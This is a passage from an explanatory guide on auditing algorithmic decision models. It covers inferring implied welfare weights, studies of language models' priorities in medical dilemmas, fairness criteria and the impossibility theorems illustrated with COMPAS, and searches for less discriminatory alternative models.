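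The auditor also needs evidence about people the policy excludes. In Mexico, the trial measured gains for potentially eligible households, and the researchers had to extrapolate to the 14% who were ineligible, though their results were similar without those households. The home-visit county has a harder problem because it visits nobody who scores 10%. To learn how visits would affect these people, it could visit a random sample of them. An agency that introduces a service gradually can get such evidence at little extra expense by choosing at random who receives it first, as Mexico did with its villages. Without a trial, the auditor must estimate gains from ordinary records, where people who received help may differ from those who did not in ways that also affect their outcomes.

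Finally, the list of outcomes must be complete, because the method treats anything missing from it as either unaffected or worthless. Suppose visits to residents who live with family also relieve the relatives who care for them, and the county considers this relief worth six prevented admissions per 100 visits. Both groups would then gain the equivalent of ten prevented admissions per 100 visits, and equal priority would imply equal weights instead of 0.4. Before choosing what to measure, an auditor should ask the people who run and use the service what it does for them. If some households cost more to serve than others, the auditor should compare their gains per unit of spending.

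### Why an implied weight is not proof of intent

An agency can produce a welfare weight without choosing one. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the benefit of extra care were proportional to the number of conditions, giving these patients equal priority would imply a weight of 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or about 0.8, on benefits to Black patients, relative to 1 for White patients. That weight would be a side effect of the decision to predict health-care costs.

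PROGRESA's weights have a similar origin. Officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical method to approximate that classification from other characteristics. Communities reviewed the resulting lists but changed the status of only a few households. Indigenous households may have ranked highly only because being indigenous helped to predict poverty. The score's designers did not have to decide whether giving a peso to an indigenous family was more valuable than giving it to another family.

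Officials may also have been wrong about who would benefit. If they expected indigenous households to gain no more than others, they may have meant to favour those households but produced a formula that implied the opposite. Björkegren and colleagues accept this possibility and see it as a reason to use their method, since officials who learn the true gains can change the policy. They claim to recover the values "consistent with" a policy, not what its makers wanted. An early version of the paper was titled *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (2021). The published title refers to policies instead, which is closer to what the method can establish.

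An implied weight is still useful to people affected by a policy, because they can ask the agency to defend the weight or change the ranking, whatever the agency's original reasons were. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a civil society group could audit a policy, such as a proposed plan for distributing vaccines, without the agency's permission and take the results to a public hearing. The group would still need the ranking rule and good evidence on who benefits.

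### Other ways to infer values from behaviour

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, they try to infer an agent's goals from its actions. They express the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome the agent might bring about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this method with revealed preference, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want. They identify two basic difficulties that also affect audits of priority models.

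Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. More data of the same kind may not help, because two sets of goals can lead to exactly the same actions. For example, any weight above 0.4 would put people living alone first on the county's list.

The method also has to assume how goals lead to actions. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from some random mistakes. Björkegren and colleagues, for example, treat departures from the best ranking as random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an analyst who models these mistakes wrongly may infer the wrong goals.

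Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot uniquely separate goals from mistakes, however many observations there are. A county that competently gives people living alone a low priority could produce the same list as one that wants to help them but underestimates how much they benefit. As Skalse and Abate explain, preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong. An auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as minutes showing what officials believed about the benefits.

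Inverse decision theory addresses the narrower problem of inferring, from someone's repeated yes-or-no decisions, how bad they consider one kind of error relative to the other. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that only uncertain cases reveal this. For example, quarantining a traveller who has symptoms but no test result reveals something about how the decision-maker weighs public health against freedom. Not quarantining a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative reveals nothing about this, because anyone would make the same decision.

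Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions an observer needs. A more precise estimate requires more decisions, but fewer are needed if more cases lie close to the threshold. The county's cases all score either 60% or 10%, so another 10,000 decisions would not narrow the range of cost ratios. If the decision-maker ignores relevant information, the method can sometimes still recover the ratio under suitable assumptions about what they ignore. Laidlaw and Russell also let the cost of an error depend on who suffers it. An auditor could use this to check whether officials required stronger evidence of need from one group than from another before helping.

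### Asking language models to choose between patients

An auditor can test how a language model ranks people by constructing cases. The auditor could describe two patients who need the same scarce drug, which would give the first ten more months of life and the second four, and ask who should get it. The auditor would then vary the second patient's gain until the model switched its answer. If it switched at four months, the implied weight on the first patient would be 0.4 relative to the second. No trial would be needed to estimate the gains, because the auditor sets them.

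Two studies use constructed medical dilemmas to measure, more broadly, which ethical principles a model's choices favour. Both use four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (being fair to others who need care).

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 US doctors. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations. In one dilemma, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promoted beneficence and nonmaleficence but violated autonomy and justice. The researchers scored every recommendation +1 on each principle it promoted, −1 on each it violated and 0 on the rest. They used logistic regression to find the weights on the four principles that best predicted each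 model's or doctor's choices, and converted the weights to shares that add up to 100%.

Each model answered every case ten times, and its recommendation rarely changed. For 11 of the 12 models, the recommendation was the same all ten times in at least half the cases. The doctors disagreed with one another far more, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. A hospital that replaced its doctors' varied advice with one model's advice would therefore apply the same priorities to every patient.

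Eight of the models had priorities within the range among individual doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. A model's explanations would have been a poor guide to its priorities, because they usually mentioned principles on both sides before giving a choice.

Chandak and colleagues found that paraphrasing the cases changed fewer than 9% of answers, while reversing the ethical considerations changed 23%. The results were more sensitive to how the options were labelled. When eight doctors labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new labels, the models furthest from the doctors stayed much the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a model differs from these doctors than that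 it puts beneficence first. The doctors were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, so another group might have set a different standard.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, studied rare diseases, where treatments can cost millions of dollars and evidence is scarce. They gave 11 models 208 short cases, each with two defensible options that served conflicting principles, and required a single-letter answer. Every model chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it.

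"Justice" can mean different things, so the researchers divided it into helping those in greatest need, correcting unequal access, distributing resources equally and producing the greatest overall benefit. Equal distribution accounted for the largest share of the models' choices for justice. It included concerns such as whether one patient's treatment would take a disproportionate share of a limited budget, so a model that usually chooses it may deny expensive treatment to a very sick patient. But how often the models chose equal distribution also depends on how many cases offered it. And without answers from doctors or patients, there is no human standard for judging whether the models chose justice too often.

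Among three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual decision-maker as when it named a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this "authority bias". The size of the effect is doubtful because they did not present the same case with different decision-makers. Of the three models' 357 responses to cases that offered justice, 324 were to cases with a committee. Justice, the value the models favoured most, was therefore probably an alternative to autonomy more often in committee cases than in the others. An auditor could test the effect properly by changing only the decision-maker.

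Chandak and colleagues found that models differed from one another about as much as doctors did, while Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between models in the principles they chose. The two studies used different cases, models and instructions. One told models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and the other asked only for a letter. GPT-4.1 wrote the rare-disease cases, which human reviewers then checked, so its assumptions about what counts as a dilemma may have affected all of those cases. An auditor should be wary of describing a model's priorities without also describing the cases.

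Answers to constructed cases also may not predict what a model does in use. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that both models and doctors can make choices that contradict their stated values. That is a good reason to study choices, but the choices in this study were hypothetical. The cases supplied the relevant facts and made it hard to postpone the decision. A model that advises real patients can ask questions, suggest a second opinion or recommend something else. It may also have to estimate how much each patient would benefit, and a mistake in that estimate could change the ranking even if the model weighted all patients equally.

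An auditor should therefore test the model with the same instructions, records and tools that the agency uses, and repeat the test whenever the agency changes any of them. The auditor should then take real cases from the agency's logs, change one fact at a time, and check whether the model's priorities match those found in the constructed cases.

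## Finding which fairness criterion the model meets, and what the impossibility theorems rule out

A model can give everyone's benefits the same weight and still make more mistakes about one group than another. A fairness criterion requires some measure of a model's scores or mistakes to be the same in every group. The home-visit county's model gives these results:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
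|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | None |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% | Statistical parity |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | Predictive parity |
| Share in need among people who score 60% | 60% | 60% | Calibration |
| Share in need among people who score 10% | 10% | 10% | Calibration |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | Equalised odds |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% | Equalised odds |

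The model meets predictive parity and calibration but fails statistical parity and equalised odds. In each group, six in ten visits are to someone who needs help, so a home visitor would notice nothing wrong. But if the visitor is a nurse with free equipment, group B has the stronger complaint, because the county misses more of its residents in need. If the visitor is an inspector, group A has the stronger complaint, because its residents who need nothing are four times as likely to get a visit as those in group B.

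### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, a similar pattern caused a public dispute about COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, and any score above the "low" band (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

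| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have a higher-risk score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool met predictive parity, since a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In a separate reply, Flores and colleagues found that the scores were also calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct, but they used different fairness criteria.

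They also argued about the data. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted an error in its survival analysis that affected four of 10,985 defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off in a way that left too many reoffenders in the data, and correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But if those rates stay the same, the positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants with higher-risk scores who reoffended, falls from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together.

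Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates also differed at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Chouldechova also showed that a tool with predictive parity could not have had equal error rates for these two groups.

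### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N* of them and wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N*, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for each correct one:

[(1 − *p*) × FPR] ÷ [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

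FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It holds for the county:

- Group A: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.40
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

Suppose that both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate. Only *p*/(1 − *p*) would then differ in the formula. It is 0.67 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so group A's false positive rate would have to be 2.7 times group B's. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly.

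An agency that scores groups with different base rates must therefore usually accept a difference in at least one of the three measures. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept positive predictive values equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thinks allowing different positive predictive values may sometimes be better.

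The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If a higher-risk score added 12 months to a sentence, the 21-point gap in ProPublica's data would mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants served an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, which does not depend on a threshold. They set three conditions:

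- **Calibration within groups.** The scores are calibrated in each group separately.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that scores can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Perfect prediction means that among people with the same recorded features, either everybody has the outcome or nobody does. The theorem covers every way of assigning scores, including human judgement and randomised methods.

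An agency can meet all three conditions in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the agency can give everyone the base rate as a score, but that score is useless. If prediction is perfect, the agency can give everyone a score of either 0% or 100%.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then, in each group:

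(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. In the county, *x* would have to equal both 0.67 × (1 − *y*) and 0.25 × (1 − *y*). That is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so everyone in need scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. In the county's actual scores, people in need average 55% in group A and 40% in group B, and the others average 30% in group A and 15% in group B.

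Calibration also conflicts with statistical parity, because if each group's average score equals its base rate, groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and shown that they could not all hold at once.

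### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorems rule out some combinations of criteria, but fewer than people often think. Petersen and colleagues point out that calibration and equal error rates can coexist, contrary to common belief, if calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the decisions an agency makes with them.

Calibration and equal error rates can both hold, as the county can show with the finer scores. These split the 600 flagged people in group A into 300 who score 80% (240 of them in need) and 300 who score 40%. If the county still visits everyone at 60% or above, it visits 300 people in group A. Its false positive rate there is now 60 out of 600, or 10%, and its false negative rate is 160 out of 400, or 40%, the same rates as in group B. The scores are still calibrated in both groups, and the threshold is the same for everyone. Predictive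 parity no longer holds, because 80% of visits in group A now reach someone in need, compared with 60% in group B. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) also constructs a case in which calibration and equal error rates coexist.

It is doubtful that this version is fairer. The county now misses 240 people in need instead of 120, and nobody in group B is better off. For this reason, *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) argues against judging models by equality alone. In its example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is more equal, but under the second, four of the five people gain at least 0.1 and the fifth loses only 0.02. However, the county now makes 300 fewer visits, and group A may welcome that change if the visitor is an inspector.

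Some combinations of criteria are possible only if the model becomes much less accurate. *On Fairness and Calibration* proves that calibrated scores can equalise only one kind of error across groups, and that any method of doing so is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. Unless the county found a better model for group B, it could give people in need the same average score in both groups only by lowering the average for those in group A from 55% to 40%. The only calibrated way to do that is to give everyone in group A a score of 40%.

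The theorems also do not determine the size of a disparity. If the county's model had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 10% in both groups, its false positive rates would be 40% for group A and 15% for group B. With a positive predictive value of 90%, they would be 6.7% and 2.5%. Group A's rate is 2.7 times group B's in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 25 points to about four. If an agency attributes a large gap to the theorems, the actual cause may be an inaccurate model.

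The choice of criterion is also open, and Kleinberg and colleagues write that they do not intend to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Calibration is an obvious requirement when a doctor has to explain a risk to a patient, but it offers little protection when a score decides who gets a scarce service. If the county had staff for only 300 visits and used the finer scores, all 300 would go to people in group A who score 80%. Group B would get nothing, although it has a third of the people in need and every score is accurate. Petersen and colleagues therefore discuss a separate requirement for such cases, that each group's share of the service should match its share of the people with the outcome.

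*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness criteria based on how much each group gains from a service can also be incompatible if they put the gains on different scales. For example, if visits prevent four admissions per 100 residents in each of two groups, the groups gain equally in absolute terms. But if visits could have prevented ten per 100 in the first group and five per 100 in the second, the first group received 40% of its possible gain and the second received 80%.

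### How often near-equality is possible

An agency may accept rates that are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This does not show how far base rates could differ, or how imperfect prediction could be, under a tolerance of, say, five percentage points.

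*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value can often all be nearly equal across groups. The study used five real datasets on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, a computer searched for a list of people for whom all three measures were nearly equal across groups. Such a list existed, at some length, for all but three combinations. Bell and colleagues suggest that allowing the measures to differ by five points between groups can be enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

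The experiment gave the computer everyone's outcome, so these results do not show that a model could find such a list from people's recorded features. Some of the lists would also be of little use. In the diabetes data, the base rate was 90% among women and 45% among men, and the only suitable lists contained 5% to 10% of the patients. The false negative rates can be similar because they are very high for both women and men. A list of 10% of the patients, on which 70% have diabetes, would miss almost 90% of those who have it.

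The identity raises the same concern for the county. Suppose the county accepts differences of up to five points in each measure, and the model's positive predictive values are 62.5% in group A and 57.5% in group B. The county can bring the false positive rates within five points of each other only by missing about 70% of the people in need. With positive predictive values of 85% and 80%, it could do so while missing only 25% of those in need in group A and 20% in group B. Near-equality is therefore realistic when the model is accurate or the groups' base rates are close. An auditor who hears that a model "satisfies all three criteria within 5%" should ask what share of the people in need it misses.

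### Whether the criteria measure fairness

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. In his example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a model predicts each person's result by reading the label. The model treats everyone alike, and no other model could do better. The people are then divided between two rooms. In the first room, half the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance. In the second, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The base rate is 50% in both rooms.

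If the model predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%, its false positive and false negative rates will both be about 20% in the first room and 40% in the second. Its positive predictive values will be 80% and 60%. The model therefore fails two of the criteria in the county's table, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair model can violate almost every criterion except calibration, although a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

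In a reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics agree that some systems can be fair without meeting the criteria, but argue that the criteria are still relevant to most systems in use and may be necessary for some. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin, a real model predicts what one person will do from data about other people. The county's score of 60% describes residents who share certain recorded facts, and someone chose which facts to record. If the records for group B contain less information, the model will make more mistakes about that group's members, who can reasonably complain.

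Others doubt that even calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares risk scores with hiring, where people do not usually consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration is also difficult because everybody belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for one but not another. The county's score of 60% is calibrated for group A as a whole, but perhaps 80% of the people with that score who live alone need help and only 40% of the rest do. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group an auditor might define.

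Smola and Smola prove a similar result for lists of criteria. If two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of checks and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. For example, two groups may have the same average score but a different spread of scores. They conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness. But in their proof, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness. Many differences are harmless, so an auditor still has to decide which ones matter.

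The coin example is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, but it doesn't justify ignoring them, because an auditor of a real model does not know in advance that the scores are as accurate as the labels on the coins.

### Where the base rates come from

Every calculation so far has treated the recorded outcomes as accurate. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued that different fairness criteria rest on different assumptions about the data. One is that the data reflect people's real characteristics, so recorded differences between groups are real. Another is that the groups are alike in what matters, and recorded differences come from how people produced the data. The model's data cannot show which assumption is right. Someone who makes the first can accept that the county flags 60% of group A and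 20% of group B, while someone who makes the second will suspect the records and want the shares to be closer.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can make a model appear to meet a fairness criterion that it fails. Suppose the county's later checks relied on hospital records and missed 200 people in group B who needed help but never went to hospital, all of whom scored 10%. Based on the records, the model would appear calibrated, and the county would appear to miss 40% of the people in group B who needed help. In reality, 35% of the people in group B who scored 10% would need help, and the county would miss 70% of those in need across the group. The true base rate would be 40% in both groups, so the impossibility theorems would not force any disparity between them.

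COMPAS has this problem too, because arrests are only a partial record of reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, two groups with the same rearrest rate will have different rates of reoffending. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring example in which Sariola and colleagues adjusted the data until the base rates were equal and the usual measures suggested parity. A disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from an audit study, an experiment that tests employers directly for discrimination.

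Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. If group A needs more help because the county closed the clinics in its neighbourhoods, the county is partly responsible for the difference that is now said to force unequal error rates. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) summarises several critics who argue that fairness measures overlook this kind of structural injustice. On this view, distributing errors evenly achieves little if the arrangements that produced the difference stay in place. The criticism affects who should answer for the result, though the mathematics still holds. An auditor can at least record what is known about the causes of a base rate gap and whether the agency controls any of them.

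Base rates can also change in response to the model. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who weigh the consequences before deciding whether to comply with a rule. An agency could first equalise the error rates, then adjust the penalties until both groups comply equally often. With equal base rates, the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity disappears. However, members of the two groups may then face different penalties for the same classification, which many people would find less fair than unequal error rates. This approach might suit tax compliance, but it would not work for the home-visit county, where people do not choose whether they need help.

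### Comparing the gap with what base rates force

An auditor can turn all this into a procedure:

1. Calculate every measure in the county's table for each group, at each threshold the agency uses, with a confidence interval for each difference.
2. Use Chouldechova's identity to work out how large a gap the base rates would force if the other measures were equal.
3. Treat the rest of the gap as avoidable until the developer shows otherwise.
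4. Repeat the calculations with a second outcome that is closer to what the agency cares about, if one exists.

Confidence intervals matter as much for equal figures as for unequal ones. In ProPublica's data, the gap in false positive rates is 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in positive predictive values is 4 points, with an interval of about 0 to 8, so the data are consistent with both predictive parity and a noticeable departure from it. The county's two positive predictive values are identical, but with only 200 people flagged in group B, the true difference could be as much as 8 points in either direction.

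The usual measures of calibration error add up the differences between scores and outcomes, including differences that arise by chance. Petersen and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on sample size, so comparing groups of different sizes is misleading. They propose a measure that corrects for much of this bias.

For the second step, the auditor can assign both groups the positive predictive value and false negative rate of the two groups combined. These are 60% and 20% for the county, and 62% and 35% for COMPAS.

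| | False positive rates observed | Gap | False positive rates with the other measures equal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County (groups A and B) | 40% and 10% | 30 points | 36% and 13% | 22 points |
| COMPAS (Black and White defendants) | 45% and 23% | 21 points | 43% and 26% | 16 points |

On this calculation, base rates account for about 22 of the county's 30 points and 16 of COMPAS's 21. The other 8 and 5 points arise because the false negative rates also differ. The identity doesn't require the county to miss 10% of the people in need in one group and 40% in the other.

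The size of the forced gap depends on the share of people in need whom the county misses. The gap would be 25 points if the county missed 10% of them in both groups and 17 points if it missed 40%, so the auditor should report a range. The gap is forced only if the agency keeps predictive parity and cannot predict more accurately. A developer who calls the gap a mathematical necessity therefore also has to defend the claims that predictive parity is worth keeping despite the gap and that no more accurate model was available.

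The remainder may also be unavoidable, perhaps because the available facts predict need less well in group B and no model using them could have done better. But the developer has the data and the alternative models, so it could show this much more easily than the auditor could disprove it.

### Why meeting a criterion does not show that anyone chose it

Developers often will not have thought about the fairness criterion their model meets, so an auditor cannot infer from the model alone that they preferred that kind of fairness. Ordinary training rewards scores that match the outcomes, so it tends to produce roughly calibrated scores, at least for groups that the features can tell apart. Petersen and colleagues describe accurate estimation of true risk as the fundamental aim of risk modelling, regardless of anyone's views on fairness. The county's developers could have produced a calibrated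 model without comparing the two groups.

Equal error rates are stronger evidence of a deliberate choice when base rates differ, because ordinary training does not aim for them. But the county's finer scores produced exactly equal error rates with one threshold for everyone, and that threshold may have come from the staffing budget. An auditor who checks a dozen measures at several thresholds will also find some that match by chance.

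Northpointe's 2016 reply was evidence that COMPAS met predictive parity, but not that anyone had aimed for it when the company first developed the tool in 1998. To establish that aim, an auditor would need evidence from before the results were known, such as a specification that named the criterion, a fairness term in the training objective, or a test that the model had to pass before launch. The auditor can also ask what the developers would have done if the model had failed.

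If the county's developers never compared the groups, the audit report should say that the model meets calibration and predictive parity, and that there is no sign anyone chose either. Once the county has read the report, it knows that the model misses people in need four times as often in group B, and leaving the model unchanged becomes a decision the county can be asked to justify.

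## Testing whether the trade-off was necessary and whether it can be changed

The county might defend its model by saying that a fairer one would find fewer people in need. An auditor can test this by looking for a fairer model that finds about as many.

An alternative model may exist because of model multiplicity. If developers retrain a model on a slightly different sample of files, or with a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), they may get one that is about as accurate but makes its mistakes about different people. The county's model makes 440 mistakes (320 unnecessary visits and 120 missed people). Another model could make just as many, all about other residents, and the two would then disagree about 880 of the 2,000 people.

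In practice, similarly accurate models usually agree more than the theoretical worst case suggests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They found that such models agreed about far more prisoners than they would in the worst case.

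For the remaining prisoners, the risk level depends on which model the prison uses. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which is a value judgement in the prisoner's favour. The prison would then treat people as high risk only if every model rates them that way. It would wrongly flag no more people than with any single model, but it might miss more who go on to reoffend. If the county's visitor is a nurse, giving residents the benefit of the doubt would instead mean visiting anyone whom at least one model flags.

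### Less discriminatory alternatives

Multiplicity matters in US discrimination law. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain how a "disparate impact" case works. A rejected loan applicant first shows that the lender's model approves fewer women than men. The lender can reply that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that would meet the need equally well with a smaller gap between women and men.

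US lenders have looked for such alternatives for years. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. All the regulated lenders had teams responsible for preventing discrimination, but their search methods varied widely. They did this work mainly because regulators routinely inspected them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact liability from its main rule on credit discrimination, so lenders may now search less thoroughly. Courts, however, have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits disparate impact.

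### How to search

The simplest way to search for a fairer model is to retrain the same kind of model many times with different seeds or samples. A broader search also varies the features, the type of model and its settings. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) did this for several datasets and kept 250 to 464 models for each. Some of the most accurate came from Fairlearn, a software package for reducing disparities, so searching for fairer models can also improve accuracy.

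An auditor can also have a computer search for the model with the smallest gap between groups. Singh and Castillo did this for RisCanvi, using data on about 17,500 releases from prison. They minimised the largest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's score. The resulting models were more accurate than the one in use and had smaller gaps. But the researchers had 17 times as much data as the tool's developers, so the improvement does not show that the developers could have done as well at the time.

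The next step is to compare the candidates. Suppose the county's contractor trains many models, each flagging 800 people, and the auditor picks out four:

| Model | People in need found in group A (of 400) | People in need found in group B (of 200) | Total found | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 360 | 120 | 480 | 30 points |
| Model 2 | 348 | 130 | 478 | 22 points |
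| Model 3 | 344 | 126 | 470 | 23 points |
| Model 4 | 320 | 140 | 460 | 10 points |

The frontier between accuracy and disparity consists of the models that no other candidate beats on both measures. Model 3 is not on it, because Model 2 finds more people and has a smaller gap. If these figures hold up, the county would have trouble justifying its current model over Model 2, which cuts the gap by eight points and finds only two fewer people. Choosing between Models 2 and 4 is a value judgement, since Model 4 cuts the gap by another 12 points but finds 18 fewer people.

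Deciding what counts as "similar accuracy" is also a value judgement. A county willing to accept at most a 2% fall in the number of people found would rule out Model 4, while one willing to accept up to 5% would not. *Algorithmic UDAP* allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10%.

Unequal base rates alone cannot justify the county's gap. Laufer and colleagues prove that they force a trade-off between accuracy and equal flagging only when a model is already very accurate. With 800 visits, the county could in principle visit all 600 people in need, plus 200 people in group B who don't need help, and so flag 40% of each group. No real model could produce that list, since it would have to predict need perfectly. But the example shows that the county is limited by the information in its files and how well the model uses it.

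*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers stop searching for a less discriminatory model when the expected benefit of training one more is less than its cost. The developer must first decide how much a given reduction in disparity is worth, which is another value judgement. After each model is trained, the method calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from training another. The developer can show this calculation to a court or an auditor as evidence that the search was reasonable.

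Hays and colleagues tested the method on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so cost would be a poor reason not to search at this scale. But each model was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 people, and the researchers expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

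### Why a search can miss a better model or find a false one

A search covers only the models someone tries, so if the contractor retrains 1,000 times on emergency admissions, it will learn nothing about models that predict a different outcome. Laufer and colleagues prove that even with a fixed target, finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing. But they also show that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get very close. The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is therefore a weak excuse for overlooking a much better one.

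Chance can also make the wrong model look best. Laufer and colleagues repeatedly drew up to 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. On a large set of income data, the chosen decision tree also had the smallest gap on the new data 73% of the time. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the figure was only 30% to 37%. On a much smaller set of German credit data, it was less than 2% for every type of model.

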